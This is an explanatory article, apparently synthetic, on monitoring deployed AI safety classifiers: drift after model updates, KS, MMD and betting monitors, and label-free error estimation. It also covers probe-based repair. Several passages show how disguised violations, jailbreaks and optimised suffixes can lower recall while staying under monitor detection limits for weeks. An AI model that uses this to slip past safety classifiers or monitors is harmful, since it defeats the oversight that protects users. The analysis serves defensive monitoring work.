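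A smaller change was hard to detect. Priye and colleagues ran a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic, and within 2,000 probes it caught only 11.3% of the shifts in which 2.5% of the confident answers became wrong. Violations are much rarer than errors were in this experiment, so changes are even harder to detect with a labelled audit.

### When the model underneath changes

Some classifiers, such as linear probes, take a model's activations as input. When a company updates the model, the same text produces different activations, so the probe's inputs change even if the users and the policy haven't.

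*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* by Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) makes the most alarming claim about classifiers getting worse after release. The researchers ran 10,000 public comments, half of them toxic, through two Qwen language models. For each comment they recorded an embedding, a list of roughly a thousand numbers that represents the text inside the model, and scaled it to length 1. They trained a simple linear classifier on the embeddings, then added random noise to the test comments' embeddings to simulate a model update.

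With noise of about 0.02, the classifier's AUC fell from around 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance. AUC is the chance that a random violating item gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so anyone monitoring that average would have seen a modest drop while the classifier was guessing. It made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8, though other figures in the paper imply the share was nearer 80%.

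Sahoo and colleagues equate noise of 0.02 with turning the embedding by about 1 degree, which would make the collapse very worrying. By their own formula this can't be right. The noise is 0.02 in each coordinate, and there are 896 coordinates, so its total length is

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6

The embedding has length 1. Random noise in so many dimensions is almost at right angles to it, so the embedding turns by about 31 degrees. A turn of 1 degree would fit noise with a total length of 0.02, thirty times smaller. A typical coordinate of the embedding is about 0.033 in size and the noise is 60% of that, so it's not very surprising that a classifier fails.

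The paper also reports a version in which every embedding moves by the same small vector. Apart from a tiny effect of rescaling, this adds the same amount to every score of a linear classifier, so the ranking of the items and the AUC should hardly change. Yet the paper reports a collapse to near 50% here too. Perhaps the code did not follow the formulas.

Sahoo and colleagues themselves warn that their noise may not resemble real updates, and say they don't know how large real drift is. Other researchers have since measured the effect of real updates, and their results look quite different.

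Tsatsos trained probes on four base models (language models before chat training) and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a model that had learned reasoning from another model's output. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test and −0.015 to +0.053 on an independent one. A real update moves similar texts in similar ways, so safe and unsafe prompts can stay on their own sides of the old boundary, whereas independent noise scatters them across it.

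*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found more damage in tests of frozen probes for four purposes on two models. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, was nearly harmless. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, lowered AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases and left it below 0.70 in 14%. The damage depended heavily on what the probe detected. Across all updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmful requests and 8% for a probe related to refusals. Duan's figures cover six layers of each model, including some that a developer might not have chosen for a probe, while Tsatsos picked the layer that worked best beforehand. This difference may explain part of the gap, but nobody has shown that it does.

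Probes that Duan retrained after the update recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the model still contained the information, but the old probe no longer extracted it correctly. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) also reports that after updates from base models to chat models, newly fitted probes typically separated harmful from harmless prompts slightly better than before. This counts against Sahoo and colleagues' other claim that chat training makes these prompts about 20% harder to separate. They compared a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with a chat model of 4 billion, so the difference could just as well come from size.

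Shire and Kim's main result is that a model update can greatly change a probe's false-positive rate while barely changing its AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze the probe and threshold, and measured the error rates before and after 16 public model updates, in 18 tests. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the chat version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version.

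Both results can be true because an update can raise all the scores together. If harmless scores follow a bell curve and the threshold cuts off the top 1%, raising the scores by 1.3 standard deviations puts 15% of them above it. Violating items' scores rise too, so the ranking stays the same and recall increases. Shire and Kim found that the change in the average and spread of the harmless scores accounted for the new false-positive rate, to within a factor of 1.5, in 90.5% of 63 comparisons. The change in the average alone did so in 73%.

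Few companies would set a threshold on a base model and then put a chat model behind it, so the most relevant tests are the four in which one released chat model replaced another. Two of these updates barely changed the overall false-positive rate, though one of them, to Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, more than doubled the false flags on harmless prompts with alarming words. An update from Llama 3 to 3.1 multiplied the overall rate by 2.25, though a new default instruction in the prompt may explain some of that. When Mistral's chat model was updated, the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of what it had been and recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, but a check based on AUC would still have passed the classifier. All four updates were to models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how often this happens with larger ones.

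Safety training of the chatbot may be the riskiest kind of update for its classifier. Shire and Kim fine-tuned separate versions of one model on general instructions and on two sets of safety data. On a logarithmic scale, the safety data moved the false-positive rate five to seven times as far from its target as the general instructions did. They trained each version only once, and some test prompts had leaked into one of the safety sets, but the other safety set gave much the same result.

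The Mistral failure would at least be easy to spot, because the update changes the scores of all 10 million exchanges. If the invented service's error rates changed in the same proportions, its flags would drop from 50,945 a day to about 3,200. Attackers who reduce recall from 95% to 60% affect only their own thousand exchanges, so the service would lose 350 flags a day, which is harder to spot.

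## Detecting a change in traffic without labels

The daily flag count uses very little of the classifier's output. The classifier scores every exchange, and a monitor can compare the distribution of recent scores with the distribution when the classifier passed its tests. This comparison needs no labels, so it can run continuously at almost no cost, but an alarm doesn't show whether the classifier got worse.

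### Comparing recent scores with a frozen reference

A basic monitor works in four steps:

1. The operator saves a reference set of scores, say 100, from a period when the classifier was working well, and never updates it.
2. The monitor keeps the latest 100 scores in a window and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives.
3. At every score x, it compares the share of reference scores at or below x with the same share in the window.
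4. It takes the largest difference and raises an alarm if this exceeds a fixed alarm limit.

The largest difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic:

D = max over x of |F_window(x) − F_reference(x)|

F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 90 of the 100 reference scores are at most 0.1, but only 68 of the 100 recent scores are, D is at least 0.22.

Two samples of unchanged traffic also differ a little by chance. For a single test with a false-alarm chance of α, the usual alarm limit is

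limit = √(−ln(α/2) / 2) × √(1/n + 1/m)

where n is the number of scores in the window and m the number in the reference. At α = 5%, the first factor is 1.36. With 100 scores on each side, the limit is 1.36 × 0.141, or about 0.19, so the window in the example would raise an alarm.

The formula assumes that equal scores are rare, but safety classifiers give most harmless text almost the same score, close to 0. Leong found that his code mishandled ties, which made D too large. After he fixed it and reran the whole study described below, the detection rate changed only from 86.6% to 86.8%.

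Freezing the reference matters when a classifier declines slowly. If the operator replaced the reference every week, scores that slid a little each week would always look much like last week's. But with a frozen reference, harmless changes also build up until they set off the alarm, so Leong recommends a rolling reference in long deployments. An operator could reasonably use both.

### Comparing embeddings

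A score reduces each exchange to one number. If many users switch from English to Malay and the classifier scores both languages near 0, D hardly moves. Embeddings keep more of the text's content, and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of them:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are different embeddings from the reference, and y and y′ are different embeddings from the window. k measures similarity, usually as exp(−distance²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The operator fixes the scale σ in advance. If both sets come from the same traffic, items are about as similar to those in the other set as to those in their own, so the result is close to zero.

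Because the alarm limit has no simple formula, the operator takes embeddings from unchanged traffic, splits them at random into two groups 1,000 times, and sets the limit at the value that only 5% of the splits exceed.

In 120 of Leong's test streams, MMD always raised an alarm on the first full window of changed items. It raised false alarms on 3 of 30 unchanged windows for one classifier, and on 0 or 1 of 30 for the other three. Because MMD detected every kind of change equally quickly, its alarms did not show which changes mattered.

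Other distances can also detect such a change. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) uses the Wasserstein distance in a simulated convoy. The vehicles switch to a more cautious mode when images of road signs differ too much from the training images.

### Why repeated tests need their own methods

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If an operator runs one such test a day on fresh traffic, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent tests is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

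One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 30 tests, each is allowed a false-alarm chance of only 0.17%, and the KS limit for two sets of 100 rises from 0.19 to 0.27. This brings the month's risk of a false alarm back to about 5%, but small changes become harder to detect, and the operator must fix the number of tests in advance.

*Who Drifted* (2026) tested monitors that use fixed items to check whether an AI judge has changed. The uncorrected rolling z-test, a common method, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams with one dataset and 67% with the other. A test designed for continuous checking raised them on 3%.

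Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on income data that never changed. The population stability index, a histogram comparison popular in industry, raised false alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 items, but on an average of only 1.6 days with batches of 200. Its usual limit of 0.2 does not adjust for batch size. The KS test raised false alarms on less than half a day in 30 on average, well below the 1.5 days expected from a 5% test, so this dataset is a poor guide to how often a KS monitor will raise false alarms. Singh also credits the Bonferroni correction with a large reduction in false alarms, but the paper's detailed counts are identical with and without it.

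An operator can also set the limit by simulation. Leong ran his monitor on 50 streams of unchanged traffic, recorded the highest D in each, and set the limit at the 97th percentile of those 50 values. This method accounts for the overlap between neighbouring windows, which share most of their scores. However, it controls false alarms only over streams of the simulated length, and the limit is a noisy estimate because it depends on the highest few of the 50 values.

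### Betting that something has changed

A betting test lets the operator check after every exchange for as long as they like. The monitor starts with one imaginary dollar and, before each exchange, bets that the score will be higher than usual. The bets are fair if nothing has changed, so growing wealth is evidence of a change. After each score s, the monitor updates its wealth W:

new W = old W × (1 + λ(s − μ))

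Here μ is the average score before any change and λ is the size of the bet, which must be small enough that wealth can't go negative.

Suppose a classifier gives only scores of 0 and 1, and 5% of the scores are 1. With λ = 2, a score of 0 multiplies the wealth by 0.9 and a score of 1 multiplies it by 2.9. The average factor is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 2.9 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the share of 1s rises to 15%, wealth typically grows by about 7% per exchange and goes from $1 to $20 in about 43 exchanges.

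If the alarm goes off when the wealth reaches $20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. When the traffic hasn't changed, the average wealth over all possible streams stays at $1, so at most one stream in 20 can ever reach $20. This result is called Ville's inequality. With unchanged traffic, the wealth is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its present value.

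With a fixed bet, the wealth in this example typically shrinks by about 5% per exchange while traffic is unchanged. After 500 unchanged exchanges, so little is left that the monitor would need around 380 changed exchanges to reach $20. A monitor that adjusts its bets loses less. Another solution, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, adds a new dollar before every exchange and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit c. This gives a weaker guarantee, which is only that unchanged traffic runs for at least c exchanges on average before a false alarm.

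In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) set the average interval between false alarms to 20,000 items. A hospital's prediction model could take years to process that many, but the invented service handles them in about three minutes. To guarantee an average of a year between false alarms, the service would need a limit of 3.65 billion, or it could monitor a small sample of its traffic.

The guarantee lasts only until an alarm. *What Changed?* (2026) points out that the operator then resets the reference and starts a new test with its own chance of a false alarm. To keep the lifetime risk at 5%, the operator could allow 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second and so on, which doubles the limit each time, from $40 to $80 and beyond. In the paper's experiments, a betting test gave no false alarms but took about 20% longer to detect a change.

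### What the guarantee depends on

The monitor must place each bet before it receives the score. One version of Leong's code, which he did not use for any reported result, broke this rule by choosing the bet from statistics that already included the current score. In a simulation with a fair coin, that version had a false-alarm rate of 40% over 500 steps, compared with 0.7% for the corrected code.

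The average score μ must also be correct, but operators normally have only an estimate. In Leong's simulations, a test with a nominal 5% limit gave false alarms in 0 to 0.8% of 500-step streams when he supplied the true average, 1.0 to 4.5% when he estimated it from 500 scores, and 0.2 to 2.2% when he estimated it from 2,000. The same error makes a false alarm more likely over a much longer stream. If the estimate is slightly too low, a monitor that bets modestly gains a little on average from ordinary traffic and will eventually raise an alarm.

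In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) deal with the unknown average by comparing each new item with a fixed calibration set. They prove that the average time to a false alarm meets its target as this set grows without limit. The proof doesn't guarantee this for any particular size, though sets of 30 items worked well in their experiments.

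Their monitor can also change what it bets on. A language model reads past items and proposes a concept in words, and the monitor then bets that the concept will appear more often. In the wristband example, the monitor might detect a surge in listings even if the classifier's scores stayed the same. On three real datasets, adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level. The proposals can depend on past traffic but must not depend on the calibration set, because that would make the comparison with that set unfair.

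The hardest condition to meet is that unchanged traffic behaves like repeated draws from the reference. Scores within one conversation resemble one another, and Monday's traffic differs from Sunday's. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that it may be more relevant to test whether the next item's distribution, given what came before it, has changed. A simple monitor doesn't test this, so it can raise an alarm on an ordinary Monday.

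### The smallest change a monitor can detect

Suppose a share e of traffic changes and the rest stays the same. If F_old is the old distribution of scores and G is the distribution among the changed items, the new distribution is

F_new = (1 − e) × F_old + e × G

and therefore

F_new − F_old = e × (G − F_old)

Both G and F_old lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1. If 0.1% of traffic changes, the score distribution moves by at most 0.1 percentage points, however strange the new items are.

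Against a very large reference, the KS limit at the 5% level is about 1.36/√n. For a change of size e to reach it, the window has to hold about (1.36/e)² exchanges:

| Share of traffic that changes | Window needed | Time on the invented service |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 185 | 2 seconds |
| 1% | 18,500 | 3 minutes |
| 0.1% | 1.85 million | 4.4 hours |
| 0.01% (every violating exchange) | 185 million | 18.5 days |
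| 0.005% (half the violating exchanges) | 740 million | 74 days |

These figures assume a single test and changes that move the scores as far as possible. A good disguise moves the scores less. When the service's recall fell from 95% to 60%, 350 exchanges a day dropped from above the threshold to below it. If no other scores changed, the window would have to cover about 150 days to detect the change.

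Comparing embeddings has the same problem. If a share e of traffic changes, the MMD between old and new traffic is e times the MMD between the old traffic and the changed items. The formula above gives the square of the MMD, so a 0.1% change produces a millionth of the value that would result if all the traffic changed in the same way.

Counting flags is better for this purpose. On one day's 10 million exchanges, at least 4,300 have to change before D reaches its limit, but a difference of about 440 flags is already unusual at the 5% level. The KS test has to allow for chance variation across the whole distribution, including the middle, where half the scores lie, while only 0.5% of scores lie above the threshold. However, harmless changes, such as exam season, also affect the count.

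Leong's experiments fit the formula quite well. With a reference of 100 scores, his simulated alarm limit was 0.292. When 30% of traffic changed, which could move the distribution by at most 0.30, the monitor detected the change in 4 of 10 streams. With a reference of 500 scores, the limit was 0.187, and it detected the change in all 10. An earlier version of his paper claimed that a betting test had an advantage over KS on weak changes, but the betting test had used 500 reference scores and KS only 100. He withdrew the claim after he gave both the same 500 and KS was at least as sensitive.

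CUSUM (cumulative sum) can detect weaker changes than a window of 100 because it adds up small excesses. It keeps a running total of how far scores exceed their usual level, with a minimum of zero. In Leong's simulation, CUSUM detected a lasting change in 4% of traffic after about 930 items, while KS was comparably reliable only when the change affected 20%. But 4% is still 400 times the share of violating exchanges on the invented service.

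### Leong's test of four safety classifiers

Leong's main experiment is the most detailed test so far of this kind of monitor on safety classifiers, so it's worth looking at what he did. He used two small classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two based on language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five collections:

- harmful prompts that a language model had paraphrased
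- text in Singlish, a mixture of English and other languages spoken in Singapore
- harmful passages inside long harmless text
- jailbreaks from public databases
- harmful prompts with a machine-optimised string of characters at the end

With 20 random orderings and windows of 100 and 200 scores, this made 800 runs, fewer than the 3,600 in his registered plan. A run counted as a detection only if the KS monitor raised its first alarm after the change began and raised no alarm on a matching stream with no change.

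The monitor succeeded in 694 runs, or 86.8%. In the other 106, it raised an alarm too early, raised one on the unchanged stream, or did both. It never missed a change. With a window of 100, the mean delay was 39.7 items, by which time about 40% of the window came from after the change. With a window of 200, the mean delay was 45.6 items.

The delays varied a lot between classifiers (means in items, over both window sizes):

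| Classifier | Paraphrases | Singlish | Long text | Public jailbreaks | Optimised endings | False alarms on unchanged streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 36.5 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 29.6 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 47.2 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 8.0% |

Paraphrases took longest to detect with ShieldGemma, while optimised endings took longest with DeBERTa. An operator who replaces one classifier with another should therefore measure the monitor's delays again.

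Some column headings don't quite match what was measured. The paraphrasing model refused some requests, so roughly 14 to 20% of the paraphrases Leong checked were refusals. The test program also cut every text to 1,000 characters, which left only the harmless wrapping in 200 of the 300 long examples, so the monitor was detecting the wrapping in those.

Leong points out a much more important limitation, which is that most of the streams test whether the monitor detects a large, artificial change in scores rather than a decline in the classifier's performance. These streams replace harmless prompts with harmful ones, so even a classifier that recognised every harmful prompt would quickly trigger an alarm, because its scores would jump. A simple count of flags would probably have shown most of these changes too. The 86.8% therefore doesn't estimate how often a monitor would detect a fall in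 recall, which affects a tiny part of the traffic and leaves the missed items with low scores.

False alarms may also be more frequent in production. Leong had calibrated the DeBERTa monitor on one source of harmless prompts. When he added general conversation, code and creative writing to the test traffic, its false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Before the test, he had removed every prompt that scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing, so the test excluded the prompts most likely to cause false alarms. On mixed traffic, CUSUM raised a false alarm on every stream in one run, but its false alarm rate barely changed in another.

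He also tried a betting test that used the same settings for all four classifiers. It gave false alarms on at most 1% of unchanged streams, but was much less sensitive with the larger classifiers. When 20% of traffic changed gradually, it detected 13% of the changes with Llama Guard, while KS detected 97%.

### When the automatic correction collapses

After an alarm, Leong's system abstains more often, which is meant to keep it reliable. It uses conformal prediction to give each item a set of plausible labels, which can contain "harmless", "violating", both or neither. The set should contain the correct label 90% of the time, a share known as coverage. The system abstains unless the set contains exactly one label.

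The rule for including a label comes from 300 calibration items with known labels. When traffic changes, weighted conformal prediction reweights those items to match it. To estimate the weights, the system trains a simple classifier to distinguish old embeddings from new ones.

For three of the four safety classifiers, reweighting the calibration items failed without any error message. An embedding has between 768 and 4,096 numbers, so with only a few hundred examples, a simple classifier can nearly always find a boundary that perfectly separates old traffic from new. Every calibration item is then classed as completely unlike the new traffic and gets the minimum weight of 0.1, which has the same effect as not reweighting. On paraphrases, Llama Guard's coverage fell from 89% to 17.5%, and reweighting raised it only to 19%. DeBERTa was the exception, with coverage that fell from 91% to 39.5%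 and recovered to 78.5% after reweighting.

A common diagnostic, the effective sample size (Σw)²/Σw², is misleading here. It measures how many calibration items effectively contribute, and a high value is normally taken as a good sign, but it reaches its maximum of 300 when every weight is 0.1.

Leong tested the explanation on Text-Moderation by randomly splitting unchanged traffic into "old" and "new". The simple classifier got 94% of its training examples right, but was barely better than chance on other examples. The remedy is to compress the embeddings before estimating the weights. With 32 numbers per embedding, coverage on public jailbreaks rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. These figures need caution because all the calibration items were harmless and all the new ones were violating, and reweighting harmless examples can't show how the safety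 classifier scores violating ones.

### Monitors that use some labels

Prinster and colleagues instead use similar weights to avoid alarms about harmless changes. Their main monitor bets on how wrong the model's predictions are, so it needs the correct answers. After a change in inputs, it reweights the old data to match the new traffic and raises an alarm only if the errors still look unusual. In a test on medical-spending data, a change in inputs made the predictions slightly more reliable. An ordinary betting monitor still raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not.

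A second monitor runs alongside the one that uses labels. It needs no labels because it checks only the inputs. If both monitors raise an alarm, the inputs have probably shifted too far for reweighting to correct. If only the monitor that uses labels raises one, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed.

In tests where that relation changed, the weighted monitor took an average of 116 to 190 items to raise an alarm, depending on the dataset. A comparable method that tracks errors directly took 537 to 803. Prinster and colleagues later found that their original theory lacked an assumption about how new data may depend on the order of past data. They added it and report that their experiments are unaffected.

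Their experiments used tables and small images, and had a correct answer for every prediction. A safety classifier rarely gets such answers, and the weights may collapse on its embeddings, as they did in Leong's study. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reduces the need for human labels by combining a few of them with many labels from another model. The method raises an alarm when the estimated error rate itself gets too high. In a question-answering test, its false-alarm rate stayed below the 15% target.

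### When there is no score at all

All of these monitors depend on the classifier returning a score. When the three reasoning models Leong tested ran out of tokens, his code gave every item the same default score. Anyone monitoring the scores would easily notice this.

A partial failure is harder to detect. Leong measured how often OpenAI's o3 returned a valid score at different token limits. Half of the simple harmless questions got a valid score at a limit of 46 tokens, but harmful prompts with optimised endings needed a limit of 117 to reach the same rate. From a fitted curve, he estimated that over 99% of the harmless questions would get a valid score at a limit of 80, but he measured a rate of only 13% for the harmful prompts. The harmful prompts were also longer and stranger, so their harmfulness may not explain the difference.

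If the invented service used such a model with an 80-token limit and its traffic behaved the same way, about 0.3% of exchanges would lack a score. Those exchanges would include 870 of the day's 1,000 violations, yet an engineer could easily dismiss the missing scores as a minor fault. If the default score counted as harmless, recall could be no higher than 13%. Replacing 870 of 10 million scores would move the score distribution by less than 0.01 percentage points, far too little for a KS monitor to detect in a day.

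Leong's code did the opposite by default, treating empty replies as unsafe, which produced false alarms instead. He advises operators to treat an empty reply as a classifier failure, which means recording it separately from real scores and retrying with a higher token limit. Operators should also choose the limit using long, harmful prompts. On Leong's curve for o3, 90% of those prompts get a score at about 164 tokens. At 500 tokens, all three models returned a score for at least 99 of 100 test prompts.

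## Estimating a classifier's errors without labels

An alarm from one of these monitors means that traffic has changed, but the hypothetical service made a claim about its classifier's errors. Several methods try to estimate the error rate from unlabelled traffic. They all need an assumption about how the classifier's outputs relate to the correct labels, and well-disguised content tends to violate that assumption.

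### Averaging the classifier's confidence

The simplest method takes the classifier's scores at face value. Let s be the score, read as the chance that an item violates the policy, and let the threshold be 0.5. The classifier's confidence in its verdict is s if it flags the item and 1 − s if it passes it. Then

estimated accuracy = average confidence over recent items

If 1,000 verdicts have an average confidence of 0.93, about 930 of them should be right, provided the scores are calibrated on current traffic. Calibrated scores match the share of verdicts that are right, so that, for example, 90% of verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 are right. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, derived confidence intervals for this estimate. The estimate beat more complicated methods in many of their simulations, but the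 best method depended heavily on the case.

Accuracy is not much use when violations are rare, but the same approach can estimate recall, because adding up s over the passed items gives the expected number of misses. The invented service misses 50 violations among 9.95 million passed exchanges, so the scores of passed exchanges would have to average 0.000005 for the estimate to be correct. If that average were just 0.0001 too high, the sum would be about 1,045 misses and the estimated recall 48% instead of 95%. An operator would need millions of labelled exchanges to check the calibration that finely.

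Safety classifiers are much less well calibrated than that. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on public datasets. They grouped verdicts by confidence, compared each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were right, and averaged the gaps. The smallest average gap for any classifier was 14.4 percentage points on prompts and 11.4 on responses. The classifiers are older models, but two of them, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, also appear in the 2026 experiments below.

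Miscalibration can also make a good classifier look bad. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and a calibration gap of 34.9 points. That F1 score means at least 86% of its verdicts were right, so overconfidence can explain at most 14 points of the gap. The rest must come from underconfidence, so the classifier's average confidence would have understated its accuracy.

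### Average thresholded confidence

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a refinement called average thresholded confidence (ATC). The operator measures the error rate on a labelled test set, say 6.8%, and finds the confidence level that 6.8% of the test items fall below. The estimated error rate on new traffic is the share of items below that same level. The scores don't have to be calibrated, but the method assumes that this share still equals the error rate when traffic changes.

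On a public set of online comments, ATC's accuracy estimates were off by about 7 points on average, compared with 11 for recalibrated average confidence. In four image tests, ATC's average error was 4 to 10 points when the new images showed familiar kinds of object, and 7 to 18 points when they showed kinds missing from the training data.

Both methods can fail on the same disguised violations. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a test of 1,000 items, with a confidence of 0.99 on 800 clear items and around 0.70 on 200 borderline ones. Later, 150 disguised violations replace 50 of the clear items and 100 of the borderline ones, and the classifier passes all 150 with a confidence of 0.99.

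| | In the test | After the disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Items with confidence 0.99 | 800 | 900 |
| Items with confidence around 0.70 | 200 | 100 |
| Average confidence | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| ATC's estimate of accuracy | 93.2% | 96.6% |
| True accuracy | 93.2% | 81.3% |

The classifier makes almost three times as many errors as before, but both estimates go up because there are fewer borderline items. (Confidence also stayed fairly high in the embedding-noise experiment by Sahoo and colleagues.)

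Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy without labels under every kind of change in the data. Suppose half of all items are type A, which are always harmless, and the other half are type B, which violate the policy half the time. The classifier flags all of B, so 25% of its verdicts are wrong. Then B grows to 80% of traffic. If half of B still violates the policy, 40% of verdicts are now wrong. But if B grew only because violations became more common, 70% of all items are violations and only 10% of verdicts are wrong. The operator can't tell which happened without labels or outside knowledge.

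*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the calibration for a change in inputs. Kivimäki (2025) acknowledges in *Confidence-based monitoring* that this method has the same two weak points as reweighting an old test result: changed labels and unfamiliar inputs. A new disguise can involve both.

### Predicting errors with a second model

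An operator can also train a second model to predict the classifier's errors. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, track the share of items with a high predicted error and raise an alarm when it grows too much. The second model can be crude. In their tests on house prices, bike rentals and similar tabular data, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, yet usually at least three quarters of the items it flagged had high errors.

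The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the second model doesn't wrongly flag more good predictions after release than it did before. Even then, the method can miss errors, because if a disguise gets past both models, the share of items with a high predicted error stays the same and no alarm follows.

Calibration has a separate problem when one class is much more common than the other. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, explain that models trained on such data tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one, so a single correction can't fix both. They found that calibrating each class separately improved estimates on ordinary and medical images.

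### One probe for passes and one for flags

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) applies both ideas to safety classifiers. Its method, RCV, adds two linear probes to an existing classifier, one for items the classifier passed and one for items it flagged. Each probe takes the classifier's internal state (4,096 or 5,120 numbers, depending on the classifier) and estimates the chance that the verdict breaks the deployer's written policy. The deployer supplies labelled examples, fits each probe on some of them and calibrates it on others.

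These classifiers are fine-tuned language models, so their internal states can contain evidence of their mistakes. They represent more information about a text than they use to classify it, and a probe can detect some of the unused information.

The two kinds of verdict get separate probes because a pass can only be wrong by missing a violation, and a flag can only be wrong by blocking something harmless. If they shared one calibration, then at any given score

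shared estimate = w × (share of passes that are right) + (1 − w) × (share of flags that are right)

where w is the share of verdicts at that score that are passes. Suppose 98% of the passes and 80% of the flags are right, and w is 0.9. The shared estimate is about 96% for both, which overstates the reliability of the flags by 16 points.

Separate probes with separate calibration agreed with the policy labels more often than a shared version in all 60 comparisons. Once the probes were separate, calibrating them separately changed average agreement by less than 0.03 points. So nearly all the gain came from letting each probe weight the internal features differently, and the calibration argument, although correct, mattered little in practice.

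RCV reverses any verdict that is more likely wrong than right according to its estimates. After a reversal, an item with a 70% chance of error counts as having a 30% chance. RCV also averages the estimates to monitor the classifier's error rate. If the classifier passes 800 of 1,000 items with an average error estimate of 5% and flags the other 200 with an average of 10%, it has missed about 40 violations and wrongly flagged about 20 items. That means 94% of its verdicts agree with the policy, and its recall is 180 out of 220, or 82%.

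The average is right only if the probes are calibrated on current traffic, which average confidence also assumes. But the probes start out much better calibrated than the classifiers that Liu and colleagues tested, with a calibration error of 1.1 to 1.4 points on held-out data.

### The alarm and the repair loop

The alarm doesn't use the averages directly. For passes and flags separately, the monitor counts verdicts whose estimated chance of being right is below 95%, and those below 50%. It compares the counts with reference rates from 2,000 items of ordinary traffic and accumulates the excess, much as CUSUM does. When any of the four totals crosses its limit, the repair loop starts:

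1. The deployer labels 300 items that match the mix of traffic at the alarm, and uses them to refit and recalibrate the probes.
2. The deployer tests the new probes on another 300 labelled items. The repair passes if recall is at most 5 points below its level before the change and the false-positive rate is at most 5 points above.
3. If it fails, the deployer labels another 300 items and tries again, up to four attempts. The whole process can therefore take up to 1,500 labels, including the 300 for testing.
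4. If all four attempts fail, the deployer fine-tunes the classifier itself and fits new probes to it.

Sandoval and Topcu present this as a way to maintain a safety case. The deployer claims that adherence, the share of verdicts that agree with the policy, will stay above a committed floor. The monitor supplies the indicator, the limits are the triggers, and the loop is the response.

Adherence is accuracy measured against the policy, so a minimum adherence level is a poor safety claim when violations are rare. The loop's acceptance test is better because it checks recall separately. But each accepted repair becomes the baseline for the next, so recall could fall by 5 points in each of four repairs, a total of 20 points, without failing the test. An operator could prevent this by comparing recall after every repair with the level originally promised.

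### How well the corrections worked

Sandoval and Topcu tested three classifiers (Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Beaver) on two public datasets of prompts and chatbot responses. They had a model judge, GPT-5-Nano, apply the written policy to each item, and they treated its answers as correct. The arrows show results before and after the corrections.

| Classifier and dataset | Agreement with the judge | Agreement with human labels | Misses caught | False-positive rate |
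|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 89.2% → 92.2% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 91.7% → 92.3% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81.3% → 91.6% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 95.0% → 94.6% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 98.7% → 95.7% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
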